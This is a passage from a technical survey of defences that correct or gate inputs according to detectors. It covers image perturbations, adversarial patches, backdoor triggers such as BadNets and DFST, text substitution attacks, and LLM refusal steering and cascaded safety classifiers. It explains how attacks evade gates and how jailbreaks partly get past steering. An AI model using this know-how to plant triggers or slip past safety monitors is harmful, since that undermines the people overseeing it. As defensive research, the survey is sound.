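| AutoAttack, whole system | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

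The accurate model alone scored 91.38% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack. The robust model alone scored 69.17% on clean images and 36.98% under AutoAttack. With the strongest training, the system scores 11.7 points higher than the robust model on clean images and 4 points lower under AutoAttack.

The top row shows the results when the training attacks don't account for the gate. Against PGD that doesn't use the gate's gradient, accuracy is almost as high as the robust model's, but it falls by 16.5 points under AutoAttack with full access. This test is much more informative than the one for DAD++, in which attackers never had access to the gate.

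The attack that also lowers α does almost no more damage than plain AutoAttack, and in the top row it does slightly less. AutoAttack may already lower α wherever that helps, because it follows the gradient through the gate, or the extra component may be weak. The table can't distinguish these explanations, so the last column adds little evidence of robustness.

On CIFAR-10, the same procedure with a weaker robust model raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 91.51% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 53.09% to 42.78%. Under PGD with full access, the system scored 56.29%. A fixed mixture with the same robust model scored 89.19% on clean images and 53.73% under PGD, so the weighting network seems to improve on a constant α. This comparison is approximate because the two mixtures used different accurate models.

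Bai and colleagues then used the best robust models of the time. On CIFAR-100, their system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack, the second-highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench when they submitted the paper. On its own, the robust model inside the system has about 10 points lower clean accuracy (75.22%) but higher accuracy under AutoAttack (42.67%), and it still led the CIFAR-100 leaderboard in April 2026. A later mixture has since overtaken the system in accuracy under attack.

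The system lost 6.17 of the 16.16 points that separate the two models' clean accuracies, and kept 38.72 of the 42.67 points of protection. By the earlier formula, a hard switch would match it with a false alarm rate of about 38% and a detection rate of about 91%, both against an attacker who knows about the gate. That false alarm rate would be poor for a detector tested on grey-box attacks. Even so, the system has a higher average accuracy than either model alone when between about 14% and 72% of inputs are attacked.

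Unlike a hard switch, a soft gate of this kind lets the designer set a minimum of one half or more for α(x), the robust model's weight. The guarantee based on the confidence gap then holds however much an attacker manipulates the weighting network's output. Bai and colleagues suggest this minimum for certified systems, but it limits clean accuracy.

### The same benefit without a detector

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the weighting network and returns to a fixed α. Instead, it changes the two models' confidence without retraining either. The accurate model's prediction becomes 100% for its top class. A function with three adjustable parameters reshapes the robust model's logits to widen the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers. An optimisation procedure picks the settings that maximise clean accuracy while keeping accuracy under attack above a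 chosen level.

Although the formula still mixes two predictions, the result is a hard switch. Suppose the accurate model's answer is A and the robust model's is B. A receives 1 − α from the accurate model and α·h_A from the robust one, while B receives only α·h_B. The system therefore answers B exactly when

h_B − h_A > (1 − α)/α.

The left side works as a detector's score and the right side as its threshold. No part of the system has to be trained to recognize attacks. The method relies on the robust model being confident when it is right, which Bai and colleagues found to be true of many published models trained by different methods.

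The all-or-nothing prediction has no useful gradient, so a standard attack could fail even if the defense is weak. Bai and colleagues strengthened their attacks to get around this. The next table compares the two mixtures, which use the same robust model, on CIFAR-100.

| System | Clean | AutoAttack or stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing, with a weighting network | 85.21% | 38.72% |
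| MixedNUTS, with a fixed weight | 83.08% | 41.80% |

MixedNUTS keeps nearly all of the robust model's protection, and its clean accuracy is 2.13 points lower than adaptive smoothing's. Adaptive smoothing has the higher average accuracy when attacks make up less than about 41% of inputs. But MixedNUTS lets the designer trade accuracy under attack for clean accuracy after the models are trained, so a different setting might close the gap. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS scored 95.19% on clean inputs and 69.71% under attack, compared with 95.23% and 68.06% for adaptive smoothing, although the two methods may have used different robust models.

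These results weaken the case for a trained detector in this kind of system. Both models already run on every image, so the robust model's confidence is available without extra computation or training a detector on attacked examples. To be worth adding, a detector would have to improve on that signal when an attacker targets the detector directly.

In *Knowing is Half the Battle*, Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues (2024) also use two models to try to raise the clean accuracy of robust networks, a method they call dual-model bounded divergence gating. Divergence between two models' predictions is a natural signal for a gate, since an attack on the ordinary model often has little effect on the robust model's prediction. Bounding the measure limits how much one extreme prediction can raise the score.

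Disagreement alone between two such models would be a poor signal, though. Of the CIFAR-100 models in adaptive smoothing, the accurate one is right on 91.38% of clean images and the robust one on 75.22%, so on at least 16% of clean images the accurate model is right and the robust one is wrong. A gate that switched to the robust model at every disagreement would get all of those images wrong. The gate needs a graded measure that separates low-confidence disagreements from high-confidence ones, as the threshold in MixedNUTS does.

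### Purifiers that add less noise to cleaner images

Diffusion purifiers offer an obvious dial for a soft gate, since the amount of noise sets the strength of the correction. At noise level t, the noisy version of an image x is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise.

As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0, so less of the picture remains. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 at t = 100 and 0.20 at t = 60. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 changes each pixel by at most about 0.06 on that scale.

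DiffPure uses the same noise level, t = 100, for every CIFAR-10 image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no single level suits every image. One picture of a dog came out as a frog at t = 100 but as a dog at t = 60. For another image, t = 100 was too little noise to remove the perturbation.

Sun and colleagues' method, SSNI, sets the level for each image with a score network. This is a pretrained network that estimates in which direction, and how steeply, images become more probable. The length of that estimate, called the score norm, is small for typical clean images and larger for unlikely ones. The noise level is

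t(x) = f(‖s(x)‖, t*),

where s(x) is the network's output, t* is the purifier's usual level and f is a function that raises or lowers t* according to the score norm. On a batch of CIFAR-10 images, the norm rose steadily as Sun and colleagues increased the PGD budget from 0 to 8/255.

A soft gate depends on that steady rise. A hard switch tends to miss faint attacks, as MagNet's detectors did, but SSNI would still add some noise to those images. Less noise should also be enough to hide a faint perturbation. Lighter correction is faster too, because the purifier takes t(x) steps to remove the noise, although the score network adds some computation for every image.

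Sun and colleagues report that adding SSNI to three existing purifiers raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, under an adaptive white-box attack. Gains on both are plausible because a fixed noise level is too high for some images and too low for others. They also argue that SSNI is more flexible, since a fixed level is a special case of a varying one. That is true but doesn't show that the score norm picks good levels. A clean image with unusual texture could have a high norm and get too much noise, which is the soft gate's equivalent of a false alarm. An attacker could also try to keep the norm low while changing the classifier's answer.

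*MANI-Pure* (2025) criticises SSNI and similar methods as largely fixed or heuristic because they ignore how the perturbation is spread across frequencies. It varies the noise within each image, adding more at the frequencies where the image is most vulnerable, and also purifies the image in the frequency domain. DAD++ uses the same observation more crudely, deleting all frequencies beyond one radius. SSNI and MANI-Pure are compatible, since SSNI's score norm could set the total amount of noise and MANI-Pure's frequency analysis could distribute it.

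Diffusion purification is also used on audio. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) applies it to systems that verify identity by voice, and cites SSNI as the step from a shared noise level to one for each input. Its preliminary experiment compares a full audio purifier with a version that adds noise without removing it, under a 50-step gradient attack. Adding noise takes almost no time and removing it is slow, so if noise alone protected some inputs well enough, a soft gate could apply the denoising steps only to the rest.

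## Patches and backdoor triggers

A soft gate sets how strongly to correct an image. When an attack changes only one region, a gate can also set where to correct. A system that finds a patch can mask or repaint that area and keep the rest of the image. In a 224×224-pixel image, a square patch covering 2% of the picture is 32 pixels wide, and the other 98% of the pixels are unchanged. A dense perturbation alters nearly every pixel, so the corrector has no clean region to keep.

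Patches also tend to stand out. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) describes how a patch creates a sharp visual break along its edge and has an unusually strong effect on the classifier's answer. Attackers accept being more noticeable because a patch works in the physical world, for example as a printed sticker on a road sign.

### Double masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, deal with a patch without first locating it. Their system hides one part of the image after another and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The defender has to assume a maximum patch size. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the masks are m pixels wide and at most s pixels apart, where

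s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, s is 33 and m is 64. There are 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture, and at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. The system then works as follows:

1. The classifier labels all 36 masked copies. If the labels agree, the system returns that label.
2. If they disagree, the system takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn.
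3. If all 36 of these doubly masked copies keep the minority label, the system returns it. Otherwise it discards that label and tries the next mask.
4. If no minority label passes, the system returns the majority label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The classifier labels most of the masked copies "gibbon", but it labels the copy with the patch hidden "panda". Adding a second mask to that copy hides slightly more of the panda and rarely changes the label, so "panda" passes the check.

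The guarantee covers every image that the classifier labels correctly under all pairs of masks when no patch is present. For such an image, no patch within the assumed size can produce a wrong answer:

- A wrong label cannot be unanimous in the first round, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label.
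- A wrong majority label cannot win by default, because the right label is then in the minority, passes the second round and ends the search.

With the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the guarantee held for 62.1% of test images against one square patch placed anywhere and covering up to 2% of the pixels. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer.

The 62.1% is a lower bound on accuracy that holds even against an adaptive attacker, unlike accuracy measured under one attack. Xiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement on 1,000 ImageNet images, using patches made to fool the undefended transformer. PatchCleanser classified 77.2% of the patched images correctly at first, but only 69.9% when the attack ran for twice as many steps and tried ten locations instead of one. The certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%.

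Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum only if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed, and assuming a larger patch lowers it. For a patch 112 pixels wide, covering a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy was 20.5%, although clean accuracy stayed above 80%. Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape. On a sample of 500 images, it was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the pixels and 49.8% against any rectangle of that area.

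### What the first round costs

PatchCleanser runs its second round of masking only when the first-round labels disagree, but the first round takes 36 model calls on every image, clean or not. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 16.7 for the plain transformer. In the worst case, when nearly every mask gives a different label, the two rounds take 1,296 calls. Using only four masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3% and clean accuracy to 82.7%.

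The certificate also limits how often clean images trigger the second round. A certified image gets the right label under every mask, so its first round is unanimous, and the false alarm rate cannot exceed 37.9%. The running time suggests a much lower rate. At 16.7 milliseconds per call, the 36 calls in the first round take about 601 milliseconds, and the average running time leaves room for only about four more calls per image. Since a second round needs at least 36 more calls, no more than about 12% of images would trigger it, provided that masked copies take as long to classify as ordinary images.

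These false alarms do little harm. A clean image loses its correct label only if masking one part of it produces a wrong label that stays the same under every second mask, or if the majority label was already wrong. This is why a gate with a fairly high false alarm rate can lose less than 1 percentage point of clean accuracy.

Running a lightweight detector first would avoid most of the 36 calls, but it would also remove the guarantee, because a patch that got past the detector would reach the undefended classifier.

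### Removing the patch, or masking every image

A learned detector can find the patch in far fewer steps. *PatchZero* (2022) uses one that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. The system flags pixels whose probability exceeds a threshold, enlarges the flagged region by a few pixels to catch the border, and fills it with the average pixel value of the data set. Each pixel is either replaced or left unchanged, so an image with no flagged pixels reaches the classifier as it was. Half the detector's training images were attacked, so its threshold should be checked on clean images before use.

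Other systems repaint the region instead of blanking it. *DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model both to locate the patch and to restore the image. It compares differently denoised versions of the image, which differ most where the patch is, and restores that region only if it has detected an attack. *DisPatch* (2025), a defence for object detectors, regenerates the image first, then copies only the regions it judges adversarial from the new version into the original. This leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but it saves no computation on clean images because they are regenerated too.

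Defenses commonly fail to remove the whole patch. The visual comparisons in *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) show that SAC, an earlier segmentation method, often left parts of the patch behind. The paper's own method, which identifies patches by retrieving similar examples, had trouble when a patch blended into a noisy background.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) returns to masking every image but drops the second round. It places the masks so that at least six of them completely cover any patch. If all the masked copies agree, the system returns their label. If they disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is no such label. The table compares the two masking systems on ImageNet with the same type of transformer, which has a clean accuracy of 84.8% without a defense.

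| Patch size | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | CertMask, clean | CertMask, claimed certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 84.1% | 66.4% | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 84.5% | 74.0% |

On images without a patch, CertMask therefore loses 0.3 to 0.7 points of accuracy. Its certified figures are less well supported, because the theorems in the main text show that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then picks the right label. If a seventh mask covers only part of the patch and also restores the right label, there may be no label that appears exactly six times, and the system then falls back on a majority that the attacker may control.

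The claim that the method needs less computation is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that its number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of the number of masks. But their masks are only 48 pixels wide for a 32-pixel patch, and by their formula, six-fold coverage takes 1,176 masks (42 × 28). PatchCleanser needs 36 calls for most clean images and reaches a similar total only in its worst case.

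### Backdoors and AntidoteRT

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the model learns to associate it with a target class. The trained model behaves normally on clean images but predicts the target class when the trigger appears. The attacker creates this weakness, whereas test-time perturbations exploit weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind. The attacker usually has to calculate a perturbation for a particular image or model, but one trigger works on almost any image without further calculation.

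*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses a hard switch to correct images containing a backdoor trigger. Usman, Sun and colleagues tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German road signs. The BadNets trigger, a small white square in the bottom right corner, succeeded on 94% to 98% of images without a defence.

The preparation needs labelled clean images and some labelled images with the trigger. Usman and colleagues record the values of the neurons in the last hidden layer and train a decision tree to separate the model's correct answers from its mistakes. The tree produces rules, each of which lists neurons and whether their values are above or below a threshold. Most mistakes on the test data come from the trigger, so the rule that covers the most mistakes reveals the target class.

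To find the trigger, the method calculates how much each pixel influenced the classifier and averages the results over all images that match a rule. It then subtracts the same average for correctly classified images. The pixels with the largest remaining values mark the trigger's position.

The system checks each new image's neuron values against the rules and keeps the classifier's answer if no rule matches. If a rule matches, the system sets the marked pixels to zero and runs the classifier again. The whole process adds about 0.07 seconds per image.

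The first column of numbers shows the share of the available triggered images used in the preparation. For MNIST, 25% is 1,250 images and 1% is 50.

| Data set | Share used | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 86.48% | 0.90% | 85.76% | 98.95%, 98.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 83.14% | 1.72% | 62.25% | 82.24%, 81.93% |
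| GTSRB | 25% | 95.43% | 0.50% | 93.54% | 96.29%, 96.32% |
| MNIST | 1% | 54.24% | 0.62% | 30.99% | 98.95%, 98.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 75.79% | 1.51% | 47.81% | 82.24%, 82.16% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 91.79% | 0.28% | 70.64% | 96.29%, 96.27% |

Clean accuracy falls by at most 0.41 points. The 62.25% on CIFAR-10 is better than it looks, because the classifier gets only 82.24% of clean images right. If every missed trigger succeeded, even perfect removal of the detected ones would give only about 68%.

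Using fewer examples hurts correction more than detection. On GTSRB, using only 1% of the examples lowers the detection rate by less than 4 points but lowers the share of triggered images classified correctly by 23 points, probably because that is too few examples to locate the trigger precisely.

For comparison, NeuralCleanse repairs the model itself, so its correction affects every input. On MNIST, it classified 90.90% of triggered images correctly, about 5 points more than AntidoteRT with the larger sample, but it lowered clean accuracy to 94.62%. AntidoteRT with the larger sample therefore has higher average accuracy unless more than about 43% of images carry the trigger. With the smaller sample, that threshold is about 6%. On GTSRB, NeuralCleanse reconstructed the wrong trigger and classified only 3.77% of triggered images correctly.

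AntidoteRT's correction depends on the trigger staying in one place. Usman and colleagues also tested it on DFST, a backdoor attack that gives the whole CIFAR-10 image a sunset style, so the pixel changes differ from image to image. The rules still detected 88.26% of these images at a false alarm rate of 2.81%, but masking pixels gave the right label for only 4.6%. Guessing the label from a second set of neuron rules raised this to about 20%. For an attack like this, rejecting flagged images would be safer than correcting them.

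### Lite-BD's staged transformations

AntidoteRT needs access to the model's neurons and examples of the trigger. Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, assume that the defender has neither and can only send images to the model and read its answers. Their system changes the image in stages and watches for a new label:

1. It shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. If the label changes, the system accepts the new one.
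2. If the label stays the same, the system removes one band of frequencies at a time and checks the label after each removal. If several bands change it, the system prefers the highest, because removing fine detail does least damage to the picture.
3. If the label never changes, the system treats the image as clean and returns the original.

The second stage catches triggers that resizing leaves intact. One attack, LF, spreads a smooth pattern over the whole picture. On a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the first stage alone got 7.5% of LF images right, while both stages together got 74.8%.

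Clean accuracy fell substantially, even though returning the original image should protect it. The table gives averages over ten backdoor attacks for one of the two super-resolution networks Miah and Bi tested.

| Data set | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, Lite-BD | Triggered images classified correctly | Triggers that still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 82.1% | 7.2% |
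| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.7% | 73.4% | 64.2% | 11.3% |
| GTSRB | 93.3% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 20.0% |

The other network lost less on Fashion-MNIST (14.4 points) and GTSRB (2.7 points) but more on CIFAR-10 (7.0 points). Miah and Bi describe the effect on clean images as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 20 points.

The likely cause is the rule that accepts a changed label, which also caused problems in DAD and REAL. A clean image keeps its correct label only if that label stays the same through resizing and the removal of each frequency band in turn. An image with a trigger often gets the correct label in the first stage and isn't processed further. This would explain why, for BadNets on CIFAR-10, Lite-BD labeled 91.1% of triggered images correctly but only 86.5% of clean ones.

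The BadNets results also allow a rough comparison with AntidoteRT, though the models and triggers differ. On CIFAR-10, Lite-BD lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy and classified 91.1% of triggered images correctly, while AntidoteRT lost 0.31 points and classified 62.25% correctly. On GTSRB, Lite-BD lost 3.5 points and classified only 43.6% of triggered images correctly, while AntidoteRT lost none and classified 93.54% correctly. Knowing the trigger makes correction much more selective, but a defender without examples of it cannot use AntidoteRT. Lite-BD takes about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.70 seconds for ZIP, a diffusion purifier.

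### What carries over from small perturbations

The same accuracy formulas apply to patches and triggers, as does the rule that clean accuracy cannot fall by more than the false alarm rate. Lite-BD must therefore have wrongly changed at least 20% of clean Fashion-MNIST images on average. Transfer is also still a problem. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains detectors on clean images and one patch, then tests them on different patches and on images with natural noise. AntidoteRT has a stricter version of this problem because its rules describe one trigger and may not match a second one in the same model.

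Methods that rely on an attack being faint or widely spread carry over less well to patches. REAL's low-entropy signal disappeared for large patches, and a filter that removes fine detail leaves a patch's broad shapes. Masking, in contrast, cannot hide a perturbation that covers the whole picture. Backdoors also differ in timing, because the attacker has to choose the trigger before the model goes into use and cannot easily change it to evade a detector added later. The attacker can still plan ahead by choosing a trigger such as DFST's, which has no region to mask.

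Noise and blur raise the scores of many detectors for small perturbations, whereas a patch detector's false alarms are more likely to come from a sticker, a logo or a brightly coloured sign. These objects have sharp edges and can strongly influence the classifier's answer, the two features that indicate a patch. For a road-sign classifier, the most conspicuous object in the image is often the sign itself, and blanking it removes the evidence needed for the right answer.

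*Jujutsu* (2021) adds a check for this by pasting the suspicious region into other images. A patch usually keeps causing misclassifications, while an ordinary part of a picture usually does not. The check could still fail for a large, distinctive object, since a stop sign pasted over a photograph of a dog may well change the label. Jujutsu also repaints the region instead of blanking it, because a blank area can itself mislead the classifier. In one example, the classifier labelled an image with a blanked region "monitor".

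## Text attacks and language-model prompts

Faint changes are harder to spread over every word of a text than over every pixel of an image, and most text attacks alter only a few characters or words. A corrector can therefore repair those and keep the rest, as a patch defence does with an image. But a replaced word can be harder to find than a patch, because it may be an ordinary word.

### Finding and restoring altered words

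An early system, DISP, comes from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

1. BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, computes a representation of each token in its context. A logistic regression then classifies the token as altered or unaltered.
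2. For each flagged token, a second BERT model hides the token, reads the two tokens on either side and estimates the embedding of the missing one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning.
3. The system replaces the flagged token with the word whose embedding is closest to the estimate, and the unmodified classifier reads the repaired text.

This is a hard switch for each token, since unflagged tokens do not change. Zhou and colleagues trained the detector on examples of character-level attacks, which change letters, and word-level attacks, which replace whole words. They then ran grey-box attacks on a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, a set of single sentences from reviews, averaged over three character-level and two word-level attacks.

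| Defence | Clean | Character-level attacks | Word-level attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 66.1% | 59.7% |
| Spelling correction | 91.7% | 87.0% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial training | 91.9% | 81.3% | 72.9% |
| DISP | 92.3% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| Spelling correction, then DISP | 92.0% | 89.6% | 78.2% |

Spelling correction beats DISP on character-level attacks because most altered letters produce a misspelling, but it does little against word-level attacks, which substitute correctly spelled words. DISP's detector also performed worse on word-level attacks. When the attack replaced words with similar ones, the detector found 55% of the altered tokens, and more than half of the tokens it flagged were unaltered.

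DISP lost more accuracy from attacked words it failed to flag than from poor replacements. When Zhou and colleagues replaced every flagged token with the original word, average accuracy under attack on SST-2 rose only from 80.8% to 84.3%, still 8 points below clean accuracy. Poor replacements can still be serious in a short text. In one negative review, DISP replaced a misspelling of "disappointment" with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

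On IMDb, a collection of full-length reviews, DISP lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 93.8%, while adversarial training lowered it to 90.0%. DISP also scored about 93% under every attack, even though its detector found only 21% of the words replaced with similar ones. The attacked reviews may have been so close to the decision boundary that replacing almost any word restored the right answer. If so, the result is better evidence that the attacks were fragile than that DISP could detect them.

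A later test supports this suspicion. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) tested DISP against two stronger word-level attacks on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Accuracy on IMDb was 68.7% under one attack and 74.1% under the other. DISP also flagged 9.4% of clean IMDb reviews and 11.9% of clean SST-2 sentences.

### Replacing rare words

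Mozes and colleagues noticed that word-level attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In one of the stronger attacks on IMDb, a typical original word appeared about 1,000 times in the training text and its substitute about 80 times. Their method, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), looks up every word that is rarer than a set threshold. If the word has a more common synonym or close neighbour in meaning, FGWS substitutes the most common one. It flags the text as adversarial if

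f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where X is the original text, X′ the version with common words, y the classifier's label for X, and f(X)_y the probability it gives that label. Feature squeezing makes a similar comparison between an image and a simplified copy. Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that at most 10% of clean validation texts set off the detector. On the test texts, the false alarm rate was 9.3% on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2.

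FGWS, which replaces rare words, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb from 41.0% to 75.4% under one of the two stronger attacks and from 47.7% to 80.6% under the other. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 78.2% and from 40.8% to 61.7%. FGWS did better than DISP in all four cases, although DISP, unlike FGWS, also handles character-level attacks.

These accuracies come from replacing rare words in every attacked text, flagged or not. Doing the same to every clean text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. A gate could prevent little of this loss because, as with Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder, the clean inputs that become misclassified after correction tend to get high detector scores.

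### Steering a language model only when a test fires

A chatbot's answer is rarely just right or wrong, so performance on clean inputs needs a measure other than accuracy. The main drawback of a safety defence on these inputs is over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. A defence can also make the model's answers to harmless requests worse, which lowers its scores on ordinary tasks. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, measures how well the defence stops attacks.

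Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Researchers make a refusal vector by comparing the activations for refusals with those for helpful answers and finding the direction that separates them. Adding this vector for every prompt makes the model refuse nearly everything.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a different group from the one behind the Mahalanobis detector, put a hard switch in front of the vector. Their method, CAST, changes a layer's activations h to

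h′ = h + f · α · v,

where v is the refusal vector, α its strength and f the gate, which is 1 if the prompt passes a test and 0 otherwise. The test uses a second vector, the condition vector c, which separates activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones. The detector's score is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which measures how closely the activations line up with the condition vector.

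The steps are as follows:

1. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over each prompt and used principal component analysis to find c.
2. A search over the same prompts chose the layer, the threshold and whether a score above or below it should trigger the refusal vector. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.
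3. In use, the gate runs the test once, while the model reads the prompt. If the test fires, the model adds v at the chosen layers for every token of its answer.

The test adds little computation, as does a detector that branches off an image classifier. Each table cell gives the refusal rate on 450 harmful prompts, then the rate on 500 harmless ones.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always on | Refusal vector with gate |
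|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |

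The gate removes nearly all of the over-refusal and keeps most of the protection. Applying the earlier formula to Hermes 2 Pro's figures gives an estimated firing rate for the test of about 81% on harmful prompts and 1.5% on harmless ones. On the larger Qwen model, the gated version refuses more harmful prompts than the always-on one. If both used the same settings, the vector must have stopped the model from refusing some harmful prompts.

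Ordinary safety training can produce similar refusal rates. Without steering, Llama 2 Chat 13B refused 88.4% of harmful requests and 3.0% of harmless ones on the same prompts. CAST is therefore most useful for adding a restriction that a model's training did not include, or for changing the restriction later. Lee and colleagues also combined condition vectors, for example to refuse hate speech or legal questions while still answering other prompts.

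The test prompts were fairly easy to separate. The harmful ones were undisguised requests rather than attacks designed to get past a safeguard, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions from the same collection as the training examples. The threshold might misclassify a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind.

### Steering that leaves harmless prompts alone

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the threshold with a matrix Δ that computes a different steering vector for each prompt:

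h′ = h + λ · Δh,

where λ is the overall strength. Ideally, Δh is zero for a harmless prompt and equal to the refusal vector r for a harmful one.

Sheng and colleagues keep the correction close to zero on harmless prompts by collecting the activations of many such prompts and finding the directions in which these have almost no component (an approximate null space). A projection matrix P discards everything outside those directions, and Δ has the form Δ̃P, so the correction depends only on the part of an activation that P keeps. They then fit Δ̃ by least squares so that Δ̃P maps the activations of known harmful prompts close to r.

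The result is a kind of soft gate, since the size of the push depends on the prompt. Like the Mahalanobis detector, it reacts to directions that normal inputs barely use. The guarantee for harmless prompts is only approximate, because Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest components as zero, and it covers only prompts whose activations resemble the collected ones.

The test used 100 harmful questions and seven published attacks. Each table cell gives the average attack success rate, then a utility score out of 100. The utility score averages the scores on two sets of maths problems, a comparison of general answers with those of the unsteered model, and the share of safe but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answers.

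| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always on | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% / 67.1 | 0.0% / 29.1 | 19.4% / 30.2 | 8.1% / 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% / 77.6 | 0.0% / 19.7 | 32.7% / 30.1 | 2.7% / 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% / 63.8 | 0.6% / 2.4 | 27.0% / 25.3 | 1.8% / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer blocks nearly as many attacks as constant steering and loses at most 1.7 points of utility. However, one attack still succeeded 37% of the time against AlphaSteer on Llama, which the averages don't show. For Llama, the seven individual results give slightly different averages from those reported, such as 7.3% for AlphaSteer instead of 8.1%.

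CAST's low utility comes mostly from scoring 0% on both sets of maths problems with all three models. Sheng and colleagues argue that its test mistook the problems for harmful prompts, but such false alarms cannot be the whole explanation. With their own refusal vector always on, Llama still solved 37% of one set and 65% of the other, so a gate that fired on every problem need not have reduced the score to zero. The vector or strength used for CAST must have been more damaging, and different settings might have given a much better result.

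*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) in turn compares AlphaSteer with a method that computes one adjustable gate value per token, and finds that AlphaSteer has a worse trade-off with general-knowledge accuracy on all three models tested. The gap was largest on Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models on which Sheng and colleagues report excellent results. Both re-runs come from groups promoting a competing method, so neither establishes how well the older method in each comparison works when carefully tuned. Sheng and colleagues did not test larger models or reasoning models.

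### A cheap probe before a costly check

Companies that run large chatbots often use a separate classifier to block harmful exchanges. Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a detector that uses less can decide which exchanges the classifier needs to check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement, called a cascade, to a 2001 object detector whose first layer rejected most negative examples with little compute.

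A false alarm in the first stage uses extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. The designer can therefore set a low threshold to catch more attacks, as long as the second stage is accurate.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a written set of rules about what is allowed. The newer version described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, targets requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

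1. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the chatbot's own activations, scores the exchange as the chatbot writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, reads the prompt and answer together.
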